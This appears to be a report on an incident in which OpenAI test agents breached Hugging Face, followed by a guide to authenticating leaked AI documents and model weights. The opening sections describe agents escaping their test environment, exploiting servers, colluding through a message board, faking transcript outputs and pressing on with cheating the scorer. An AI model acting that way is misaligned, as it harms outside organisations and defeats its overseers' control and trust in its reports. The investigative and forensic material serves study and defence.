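Waiting too long to restore service prolongs the disruption for users of a company like Hugging Face, but restoring it too early can restart the attack. NIST advises organisations to verify that backups are intact before using them, but this check does not remove vulnerabilities in the backed-up software.

OpenAI brought its rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, after blocking the route the agents had used to become administrators. Cyber tests resumed the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents again reached the internet, and they later exploited another flaw that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI had repaired the fault it had found without understanding how persistently the agents would look for others. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or appreciate why it mattered.

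After 20 July the company was more cautious. It rebuilt the affected systems, removed Artifactory from the test environment and began deciding case by case which work could restart. These steps delay research, but a laboratory can usually postpone an internal test more easily than a company can keep a website offline.

### How the attribution changed

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. It suggested the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents were running inside a laboratory that had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, it asked only about its own data. Even the alert of 19 July did not at first seem connected to Hugging Face.

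OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the two incidents by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the storage account that its agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It reported that it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

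None of these matches would have been conclusive alone, because two thieves can steal the same credential and an outsider can misuse a company's server. Together, the matches made coincidence very unlikely, and neither company could have established all of them without the other.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were connected to the Hugging Face breach, but this didn't settle who was at fault. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

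OpenAI first described the models behind the Hugging Face breach as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In August, OpenAI described the main attacker as an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol, and its technical report added that the company had never intended to release it. METR attributed about 95% of the agents to that model and 5% to Sol. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also said that its next model, Astra, was not involved. However, some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same model family as Astra.

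### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their main finding was that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had used the board to cooperate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

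OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it even to its own researchers, so the investigators could not query it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and depended on the data OpenAI supplied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything it saw dated from 7 July or later. The 956 secrets therefore fell outside the investigation.

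*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, lists other excluded subjects, including the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face is better placed than METR to confirm the figures of 41 servers and four repositories.

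OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the narrow scope and OpenAI's editorial control. One argued that the report was not independent because the team's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. The investigation produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI chose which questions the team could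 ask.

The volume of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR therefore relied heavily on Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol's agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

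### Agent transcripts as evidence

Software records an agent's transcript as the agent works, so the transcript is usually much better evidence of what the agent did than a later explanation from the agent or its developer.

Agent transcripts are imperfect evidence of what happened. METR's transcripts had times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those times and checked its method against 20 exact ones. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. At least 96 of them, or more than 7%, also contained results that an agent had deliberately faked. In one, a command that should have displayed one word and then paused instead returned immediately with a different word. The fakes that METR found were all small, obvious tests, but a better fake would have been harder to find. Investigators can reduce this risk by comparing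 transcripts with records the agent did not control, such as Hugging Face's logs.

Names on the message board were weak evidence of who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. METR checked authorship by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one.

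Written reasoning is good evidence of what an agent had noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, concluded from the agent's behaviour that it "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that METR read make it unlikely that the models failed to see their work as cheating, a possibility Fortune raised. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

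The agents' reasons are harder to establish, because the reasons they state are also model output and may leave out what influenced their choices. METR had Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. In Sol's classification, 97 expressed interest in the program that scored the test, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 21 in helping other agents. Most gave several reasons. Sol labeled learning about the scoring as the main motive for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30, but METR did not check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's August report still described the agents as looking for solutions.

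The reasoning can nevertheless explain behaviour that would otherwise make little sense. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so according to METR the agents could simply have submitted the answers.

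Investigators can use patterns across many runs to test the reasons agents give, without relying on the agents' honesty. Many agents complained that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks encouraged the cheating, though agents also joined the board more often when they had more time to work, and hard tasks take longer.

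A better test would be to rerun the same model on tasks it could solve and see whether it still attacked. METR could not do this with the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. For these investigations to work, a laboratory would have to preserve the model's transcripts and keep the model in a state that investigators can safely run.

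## Testing whether a leaked document is genuine

METR's investigators knew that the agent transcripts they read had come from OpenAI. A reporter with a leaked memo often has only the file and an anonymous source, who may be mistaken or lying. Testing whether the memo is genuine means answering four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that helps | Example of a failure |
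|---|---|---|
| Is the file unaltered? | Hashes, digital signatures, a second copy | Someone adds a paragraph to a real memo |
| Did it come from the named organisation? | Provenance, digital signatures, insiders | An outsider writes a memo and adds the company's logo |
| Is it complete? | Page numbers, reply chains, a second copy | A source passes on an email without the reply that corrected it |
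| Is what it says true? | Evidence from outside the document | An engineer's real memo contains a wrong forecast |

Whether a memo is genuine, unaltered and accurate are separate questions, because a forged memo can be unaltered and a real one can be entirely wrong. Technical claims need separate checking, so the checks below mainly concern alteration, origin and completeness.

### The checks in order

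The recipient should first preserve the file exactly as it arrived, record its hash and work on a copy, because later steps can damage the original. An email should stay in electronic form with its full header, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. A screenshot omits the header, which often contains the best evidence of where the email came from.

The next step is to establish provenance by asking the source how they got the document, who else could open it and whether they have anything that came with it. The email that delivered a memo, for example, gives the reporter much more to test. Some sources won't answer, often for good reasons, and the reporter then has to rely more on the remaining checks.

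Metadata are details that software stores with a file, such as the author's name, the creation date and the program used. Anyone can edit them in seconds, so metadata that fit the source's story support it only weakly. Metadata that contradict the story need an explanation, but it may be innocent, since exporting a memo to PDF can give it a new date. Conversion can also damage the text. According to TechYes, the forensic examiner Craig Ball suspected that the odd characters throughout released emails of the financier Jeffrey Epstein came from a mismatch between the program that sent the emails and the one that printed them to PDF.

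A reporter can compare the document's layout, date format, team names and project names with those in documents known to be genuine. A match is useful only if a forger would have had trouble producing it. Anyone can copy the style of a laboratory's public blog, but few outsiders know what its engineers call an unannounced model.

The reporter next checks any digital signatures. It is best to contact the organisation and independent insiders last, because asking them may alert people who will remove other evidence or look for the source, and because the reporter can by then ask precise questions. It is also best to have an insider describe the memo before seeing it, since someone who has just read a convincing document may sincerely believe they recognise it even if it is fake.

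### How to verify an email's signature

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is a standard that lets a mail server sign the messages it sends, mainly to help other servers filter out spam and faked senders. The signing organisation keeps secret the private key needed to make a valid signature. It publishes a matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names such as example.com, so that anyone can check the signature.

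Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the procedure. Free software does it in a moment, but the steps explain what the result means:

1. Read the signature line in the email's header. It names the signing domain and a "selector", which identifies one of that domain's keys. It also lists the header lines that the signature covers, and contains a hash of the message body and the signature itself.
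2. Fetch the public key from the DNS. If the domain is example.com and the selector is brisbane, the key is at brisbane._domainkey.example.com.
3. Convert the message to the standard form named in the signature line. One such form ignores small differences in spacing, which mail servers sometimes introduce.
4. Compute the hash of the body and compare it with the hash in the signature line.
5. Compute a hash of the listed header lines together with the signature line, leaving out the signature value, and use the public key to check the signature against it. Because the signature line contains the hash of the body, this step ties the body to the headers.

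If both comparisons succeed, someone with the domain's private key signed this body and these header lines, and nobody has changed them since. The body includes attachments, so a valid signature can also show that a memo is the same file that someone emailed. Specter, Park and Green warn in *KeyForge* that a thief who breaks into a mailbox can therefore prove to a blackmail victim or a buyer that the messages are authentic. Reporters benefit from the same property, though the standard's designers did not intend DKIM for archiving messages.

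A DKIM signature on a leaked email belongs to a domain, so it cannot establish who wrote the message. It was not intended as "strong cryptographic proof about authorship or contents." An intruder using an employee's account gets a valid signature, and so does an administrator who sends a message in someone else's name. Anyone who steals or cracks the private key can sign any message. In 2012 Google was still using keys so short that an outsider could crack one within hours on rented computers.

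The signature may not cover the whole message. An optional setting limits the signature to the first part of the body, and anyone can then add text below that point without invalidating it. Header lines not listed in the signature are also unprotected. Some mail programs show only the first of several "From" lines, so an investigator should read the raw message as well as the displayed version.

A valid signature on an email does not prove that the signer sent it to the person who has it. In a 2025 phishing campaign, criminals re-sent messages that carried Google's valid signature and the address no-reply@google.com, and Gmail displayed them without a warning, according to the email security company DuoCircle. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a successor to DKIM signatures that would let each organisation record that it handled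 a message. This would give investigators something closer to a chain of custody, but it was only a proposal in January 2026.

A failed DKIM check is much weaker evidence of forgery than a successful check is of authenticity. Mailing lists often add a footer, which breaks the signature. Companies also withdraw old keys, so an investigator with an old email may need an archived copy of the key and a reason to trust the archive. Crocker and colleagues tell mail systems to treat a message with only a broken signature as if it were unsigned, and reporters should do roughly the same. Many leaks from AI laboratories are memos, chat messages or web pages, which have no DKIM signature.

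Authenticating even a large set of emails may require several methods. Bloomberg News (2025) tested thousands of Epstein's emails and had four independent experts review its methods. It strongly authenticated only a portion of the emails, but found no meaningful evidence of fakery. According to Talking Biz News' *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails*, the reporters said they also used public information and interviews with people involved.

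Bloomberg also found that someone had deleted some of the emails. Signatures on the remaining emails could not have shown what the deleted ones contained. A second copy of the account can help identify missing emails, though the copies may differ for innocent reasons. Distributed Denial of Secrets, which archives leaked data, received a copy of the same account that ended in December 2021, while Bloomberg's included emails from 2022. beSpacific reports that Bloomberg's copy was probably made slightly later.

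### Combining the checks

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a check supports a document. It is the probability of getting the result if the document is genuine, divided by the probability of getting it if the document is fake. To combine several checks, multiply the initial odds by each ratio:

Final odds = initial odds × first ratio × second ratio

Suppose a reporter receives a memo about an unreleased model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. The memo contains a project name that she cannot find in any public source. She thinks 60% of genuine memos of this kind would contain such a name but only 10% of forgeries would, so she multiplies the odds by 6. An employee then correctly describes the memo's argument before seeing it. The reporter considers this five times as likely if the memo is genuine as if it is forged, so she multiplies the odds by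 5. The final odds are ¼ × 6 × 5, or 7.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 88% (7.5 ÷ 8.5).

If the employee has never seen the memo and only confirms that the project exists, the first ratio already includes most of that evidence, because a forger who knew the project's name would pass both checks. The employee's answer might then have a ratio of only 1.5, making the final odds 2.25 to 1, or 69%. It is easy to count the same evidence twice, especially when five news sites repeat one anonymous source.

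The initial odds are a matter of judgement, so it is worth trying several:

| Initial odds | Separate checks (6 × 5) | Overlapping checks (6 × 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 to 4 | 88% | 69% |
| 1 to 20 | 60% | 31% |

Evidence against the memo also belongs in the calculation. If the reporter would expect its layout in 5% of genuine memos and 50% of forgeries, the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds that the memo is genuine then fall from 7.5:1 to 0.75:1, a probability of about 43%. These figures are too rough to print. The calculation is useful mainly because the reporter has to consider how often a forgery would have passed the same check.

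### The Google memo, 2023

On 4 May 2023, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, the text of an internal memo by a Google researcher it did not name. The researcher argued that neither company had a moat (a lasting advantage over competitors) and that independent developers sharing their work would overtake both.

The leaked Google memo had poor provenance. An anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server and allowed SemiAnalysis to republish it. SemiAnalysis wrote that it had verified the memo's authenticity but did not explain how, so readers had to trust it. It also said that it had changed the formatting and removed links to internal web pages. The formatting may not matter, but the links would have been useful evidence, because an employee could have opened them and a forger is unlikely to know many working addresses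 on Google's internal network.

The best public evidence that the memo was genuine came a day later, when Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, and reported that he had posted it on an internal system in early April. A person familiar with the matter said employees had shared it thousands of times. This account would have been easy to contradict if it were false, because Sernau could have denied writing the memo and thousands of colleagues would have known they had never seen it.

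Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, later told The Verge, "I think that memo was real." He added, according to TechYes, that he had not read it in detail, so he was not vouching for the wording. His belief may also have come partly from press coverage, in which case it would not be a fully independent check.

This evidence strongly suggests that the memo came from a Google employee. It is weaker evidence that the published text matches his word for word, though nothing public suggests that it doesn't. The published version is also missing the links. The memo did not state Google's position. SemiAnalysis called it one employee's opinion, and both SemiAnalysis and Hassabis disagreed with it. People who quoted the memo as an admission by Google therefore misdescribed it, even though the document was genuine.

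### Anthropic's exposed drafts, March 2026

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could retrieve them. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the system Anthropic used to manage its website made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, and it would return unpublished files without a login to anyone who sent the right request. Anthropic blamed the exposure on "human error".

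One of the files was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. Its provenance was unusually good because the reviewers could get it directly from Anthropic's own storage rather than through a source who might have edited it. An intruder could in principle have planted a file there, but read access does not normally include permission to add files.

The draft's format was also consistent with a genuine document. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, describes the draft as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date. It had two names for what appeared to be the same model, Mythos and Capybara. Two names would be suspicious in a finished announcement but make sense in a draft if the company had not settled on one. Many of the other files were unused logos, banners and images for old blog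 posts. These files support the collection's authenticity because a forger would have little reason to make them and a reviewer can compare them with what Anthropic has published.

Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge reviewed the material. Nolan writes that they had "separately located and reviewed" the documents, while Quartz reports that both assessed them at Fortune's request. The difference matters a little because two people who find the same file independently confirm where it was, which they cannot do by checking whether a reporter's copy looks right.

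Anthropic closed public access after Fortune contacted it, so nobody could retrieve the files again. Before asking for comment, a reporter in this position should save the files, record their addresses, hashes and time of retrieval, and preferably have someone else retrieve them too.

Anthropic's reply largely settled where the files came from. A spokesperson called them "early drafts of content considered for publication" and confirmed that the company was testing a new model, the most capable it had built. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April then supported the model name in the files.

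The reply confirmed less about the draft's contents. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, while the spokesperson mentioned only "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity and other areas. A company may well have softened or dropped a claim between an early draft and publication, so reporters should attribute such claims to the draft. A comparison with competitors' models also needs test results to support it, whoever wrote it.

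### Forgeries in a genuine collection

*Tainted Leaks* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a method of deception that a casual check would miss. The group uses the term "tainted leak" for false information that someone deliberately places in a larger set of stolen but authentic material, which makes the false information look reliable.

In October 2016 someone tricked the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, into entering his password on a fake Google page. About two weeks later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hackers, published documents from his email. Most showed no sign of changes, but one had been altered. It was a report Satter had written about an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Satter gave Citizen Lab the original, so its researchers could compare it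 with the published version line by line.

The forger had removed references to Radio Liberty and expanded the list of articles from 14 to 24. Almost all the added articles were real but unrelated to the project. Several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The changes made it look as if Satter was paying Russian journalists and activists to attack President Putin, and Russian state media presented the document as evidence of a CIA plot. A reporter who looked up the added articles would have found them, and might have taken that as confirmation that the document was genuine.

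CyberBerkut posted the report as screen captures, which contained no metadata from the original file. In documents from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-maker, forgers also left small mistakes. One put a sum of money in the column for approval dates, and another changed "news site" to "news sites" without removing the "an" before it. Such errors are grounds for suspicion, but real documents have typing mistakes too, so the comparison with the originals was much stronger evidence.

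Random checks are a poor way to catch a few forgeries among many genuine files. If five of 3,000 files are forged, a reporter who thoroughly checks 100 chosen at random has only about a 16% chance of including even one forgery. It is better to check every document that the story depends on, starting with the most damaging. The likelihood calculation likewise has to apply to the particular document, or even paragraph, not the whole collection.

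A breached laboratory may be unable to prove that a leaked document was altered. It might have to release the confidential original to do so, which a contract or an investigation could forbid. Someone falsely accused in the altered passage may have no access to the original at all. The laboratory can sometimes let a trusted outsider compare the two versions, or confirm that one passage is false without releasing the rest.

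An organisation can also plant fakes in its own files. After someone published documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in the 2017 French presidential election, the campaign quickly announced that some were forged. Its staff later claimed that they had planted some fakes to waste the intruders' time, a claim Citizen Lab treated as unresolved. If it is true, a document taken from the campaign's own computers could still have been fake.

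### AI-written fabrications

Language models make some of these checks less useful. A model can imitate a laboratory's style in a minute from a few of its published posts, without the kind of grammatical mistake that helped expose the altered grant documents. Suppose 80% of genuine memos and 20% of forgeries used to have the right style, a ratio of 4. If 70% of forgeries now have it, the ratio falls to about 1.1. A large volume of material is also less reassuring, because a forger can generate hundreds of dull supporting emails.

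Software that claims to detect AI writing, even if it works, cannot establish whether a leaked document is genuine. Employees of AI laboratories are among the people most likely to draft a real memo with a chatbot, and a forger can still write by hand. Screenshots of chats are suspect even when no AI is involved, because anyone can change the words on a web page before taking the picture.

A forger with only public information cannot produce a valid signature without the key, and would struggle to guess internal facts that later prove correct. If a reporter hashes a memo in March that names an unannounced model, and a model with that name appears in April, the reporter has good evidence that the memo is genuine. However, a forger with access to stolen material may also know such facts. Satter's altered report mentioned a forthcoming newspaper article, which suggested inside knowledge, but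 Citizen Lab never found an article that matched the description.

### Marked copies

A marked copy is a version of a document that its owner has changed slightly so that it identifies the recipient. The mark may be a synonym, a comma, the spacing of a line or a different figure in a table. Ten places with two alternatives each allow 1,024 versions. If a laboratory gives each of 800 employees their own version of a memo and a newspaper prints the full text, the laboratory can look up whose copy it was.

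Marks that identify each recipient's copy complicate authentication because two genuine copies will have different hashes and slightly different wording, which looks like tampering. A reporter who seeks confirmation by sending the laboratory the file, or even reading out a long passage, may also reveal the source through these marks before publishing anything. It is safer to describe the contents and ask about particular facts.

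Comparing copies from two sources reveals only some of the identifying marks. If the owner randomly assigned ten marks with two versions each, two copies will match on about five of them, and the reporter won't notice those. Three copies will still match on two or three. Paraphrasing removes marks in the wording, but not a false number that the owner gave to only one person. A reporter could correctly authenticate the document and still publish that false number.

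### Denials, silence and takedown notices

A denial does not always dispute that a document is genuine. An employee may have leaked a real document even if the company says "we have found no breach", and a document that the company says "is not our policy" may be a real draft. A denial of one detail may not cover the rest. The most useful denials are specific enough to check, such as a statement that the supposed author left the company a year before the memo's date. Denials can also be false. After the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, some people disowned messages that had valid signatures from Google's servers.

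A laboratory's silence is usually very weak evidence of whether a leaked document is genuine. If a laboratory declines to comment on 80% of genuine documents and 70% of forgeries, its silence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favor of authenticity. Many companies have a policy of not discussing leaks, partly so that nobody can infer anything from their silence.

Partial confirmations are more informative, but reporters tend to treat them as confirming more than they do. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally released around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, at the end of March 2026. Anthropic confirmed that some of its internal code had leaked, but this did not authenticate every copy that later circulated, since anyone passing on a copy could have added malicious code. Likewise, when Anthropic closed the store that held the Mythos drafts,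 it in effect confirmed that it controlled the store, but not that every file in it was accurate or final.

A copyright takedown notice from a laboratory is fairly good evidence that a document came from there, because the sender normally has to claim rights in the material, and a laboratory has little reason to claim someone else's forgery. But the notice may cover an archive that the laboratory only partly wrote, or a forged memo that copies a few real paragraphs. An impostor may also have sent it, so a reporter should check with the laboratory. If there is no notice, that is weak evidence of forgery, since a laboratory may not want to draw attention to a real document.

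## Testing whether a leaked model is genuine

Anyone who downloads a leaked model can question it, which they can't do with a leaked memo. But someone could fake a leak by training an open-weight model on answers from a laboratory's paid service and posting the result as the laboratory's stolen weights. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it could give the fake much of the original's style and some of its ability.

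A posted file can also be genuine without being an exact copy. It may be a compressed version of the stolen model or a new model that someone built from it. Most tests detect only some of these cases.

### Opening the file safely

As with a memo, the first step is to record the file's hash, which does not require loading the model. Loading it is riskier because many older model files use pickle, a Python programming language format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. A program that opens a pickle file may carry out those instructions. A criminal who posts malicious code under a famous model's name can expect many people to open it, some on computers that hold passwords or unpublished work.

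Safetensors, a newer format, stores weights without executable code. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, is also meant to hold only data. Neither format protects against a bug in the program that reads the file. A model may also come with separate code, which some software runs if the user chooses to trust it.

It is therefore best to open an unknown model on a computer with no network connection and no credentials, and to leave that option off. A virus scan is worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Even if the file is harmless, its author may have trained the model to misbehave, so a tester should not let it run commands or read email.

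### What to compare

The table shows how four common changes affect each comparison. Merging combines layers or weights from one or more models into a new one.

| Comparison | Access needed | Fine-tuning | Compression | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file and a trusted hash | Breaks the match | Breaks the match | Breaks the match | Gives no match |
| Architecture settings | Both models' settings | Usually leaves them alone | Usually leaves them alone | Can change the number of layers | May copy them or not |
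| Tokenizer (the table that splits text into units) | Both tokenizers | Usually leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Usually leaves it alone | May copy it or not |
| Answers to fixed prompts | Permission to question both models | Can change them a lot | Changes some | Can change them a lot | Can make an unrelated model look like a copy |
| Output probabilities | Both models, or services that reveal probabilities | Shifts them | Shifts them slightly | Shifts them | Can bring an unrelated model closer |
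| Weights | Both sets of weights | Usually leaves a clear link | Rounds them, but can leave a clear link | Can move or repeat layers | Leaves no link |

A leaked model file is genuine if its hash matches one from the laboratory or from an authorised copy, such as the copies of Meta's LLaMA that approved researchers had when it leaked in 2023. A different hash is only weak evidence that the model is fake, because converting the file to another format changes its hash.

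Matching architecture settings are also weak evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined 21 public models that shared an architecture but came from six models that their developers had trained separately from scratch. If most forgers would start from the same open model, such a match would have a ratio close to 1 in the likelihood calculation used for memos.

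Output probabilities are the chances a model gives to each possible next token. They contain more information than the answers alone, since two models can produce the same word but give it very different probabilities. But Zhu and colleagues found that the overall difference in probabilities did not reliably separate related models from unrelated ones. CodeLlama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

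Probabilities can also reveal which number format a service uses. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could distinguish four formats, from 32-bit to 8-bit, using 20 probabilities from a single request. If a laboratory's service and a leaked file use different formats, that might explain small differences in their answers, but it would not rule out a common origin. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that even one service's probabilities usually vary between runs, so a tester should repeat each request and compare averages.

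### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan linked to it the same day. The model did surprisingly well on benchmarks, and users began to wonder whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

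Several clues suggested that the model came from Mistral. The uploader's description, *miqu 70b*, listed Mistral's prompt format (the markers that separate questions from answers). In the Hugging Face discussion *Arch speculations*, one participant passed on reports that the answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral offered only as a service. The model was also unusually good at French, according to the user Nexesenex, whose page *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* contains many test results.

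None of this ruled out an imitation, because anyone can adopt a prompt format and a model distilled from Mistral's would give similar answers. A participant in the discussion thought someone had probably trained miqu on a Mistral dataset, but could not tell whether the dataset was Mistral's own or an outsider had rebuilt it from questions and answers.

Miqu was the same size as Meta's Llama 2 70B and apparently used the same tokenizer, and one participant suspected it was just a fine-tuned version of that model. But one setting, which affects how a model keeps track of word positions, was 1,000,000 instead of Llama 2's usual 10,000, and miqu could handle 32,000 tokens of text at once rather than about 4,000. Meta's CodeLlama also used 1,000,000 for that setting, but Nexesenex ruled out its 70B version partly because it scored 76% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, while miqu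 scored about 86% at a similar level of compression.

The files' format made closer checks harder. Miqu Dev had posted only three compressed versions, and the best used fewer than six bits per weight instead of the usual 16. A participant who looked at the architecture skipped the weight comparison because it was "annoying to do" outside the standard format. Other users converted the files back to 16 bits, but this could not restore the detail lost in compression.

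Compression also changed the scores. Nexesenex made several smaller versions from the same leaked file, and their results on 313 MMLU questions ranged from 39% to about 50%. Someone who compared the smallest version with Mistral's service could easily have concluded they were different models.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled most of the argument. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The users who saw signs of Llama 2 in the file and those who saw signs of Mistral were both right.

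Mistral's claim to the model leaves little doubt about where miqu came from, but Mensch's statement is the only evidence that a customer's employee was responsible. The statement, as VentureBeat quotes it, does not name Mistral Medium, although Dataconomy (2024) reported the confirmation under a heading about a Mistral Medium leak. Some people had suspected Mistral of leaking the model for publicity, and its relaxed response did little to dispel that suspicion. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the files, and that Mensch suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader "might consider attribution".

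### A test that compares weights

Zhu and colleagues developed a statistical test that would have helped with miqu. Its null hypothesis is that two models began training from independent random weights. Fine-tuning a copy of a model violates this hypothesis, but training a new model on the same data does not.

The test relies on the hidden units in each layer, which are small calculating elements whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling them together with their connections does not change the model's answers. If two models began independently, unit 1 in the first has no more reason to resemble unit 1 in the second than unit 500. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in their places. The main version of the test has four steps:

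1. In each layer, pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Measure whether the pairs are in the same order in both models.
3. Calculate the probability of an order at least this similar if the models were independent. This is the layer's p-value.
4. Combine the p-values of all the layers into one.

The measure in the second step is Spearman's rank correlation:

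r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two members of a pair. In a layer with only four units, if each unit matches the one with the same number, every d is zero and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10, and r is 1 − 60 ÷ 60, or 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

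Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of their 21 models. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. At a threshold of 1%, a tester should expect to link one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs by mistake, but could lower the threshold to one in a trillion and still identify every related pair. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2, although Llemma, a mathematics model, had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2.

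A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units after copying the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which compares two parts of each layer that a thief would probably have to shuffle together. It works between models with different architectures. It also detected the link between a larger model and the smaller ones Meta made by cutting it down, and it still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's main processing layers from scratch.

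The second version of the test has no exact guarantee against false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. At one stage the p-value was 0.027, which would have been a false alarm at the common 5% threshold. Related pairs gave far smaller p-values, so a stricter threshold would avoid this mistake.

Neither version of the test detects distillation, because a model trained on another's answers can start from its own random weights. The test can therefore expose an impostor trained on the real model's answers, provided the tester has the real weights to compare. Outsiders usually don't have them, so the laboratory would have to run the test itself or let someone it trusts do so.

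Outsiders can test whether a leaked model is related to an open one. Zhu and colleagues found an unmistakable link between miqu and Llama 2 70B, even though their copy of miqu must have come from the compressed files. This supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but it cannot show who retrained it. The test also does not show which model was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. A link to an open model would often suggest a fake, because a forger would probably start from one, but a real laboratory may have done so too.

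### A test that compares answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires querying the models. The test gives each model random prompts with no obvious continuation and counts how often two models choose the same next token. A high count alone does not show that two models are related, because capable models often agree. Two of the pre-trained models in the study chose the same token for 64% of prompts.

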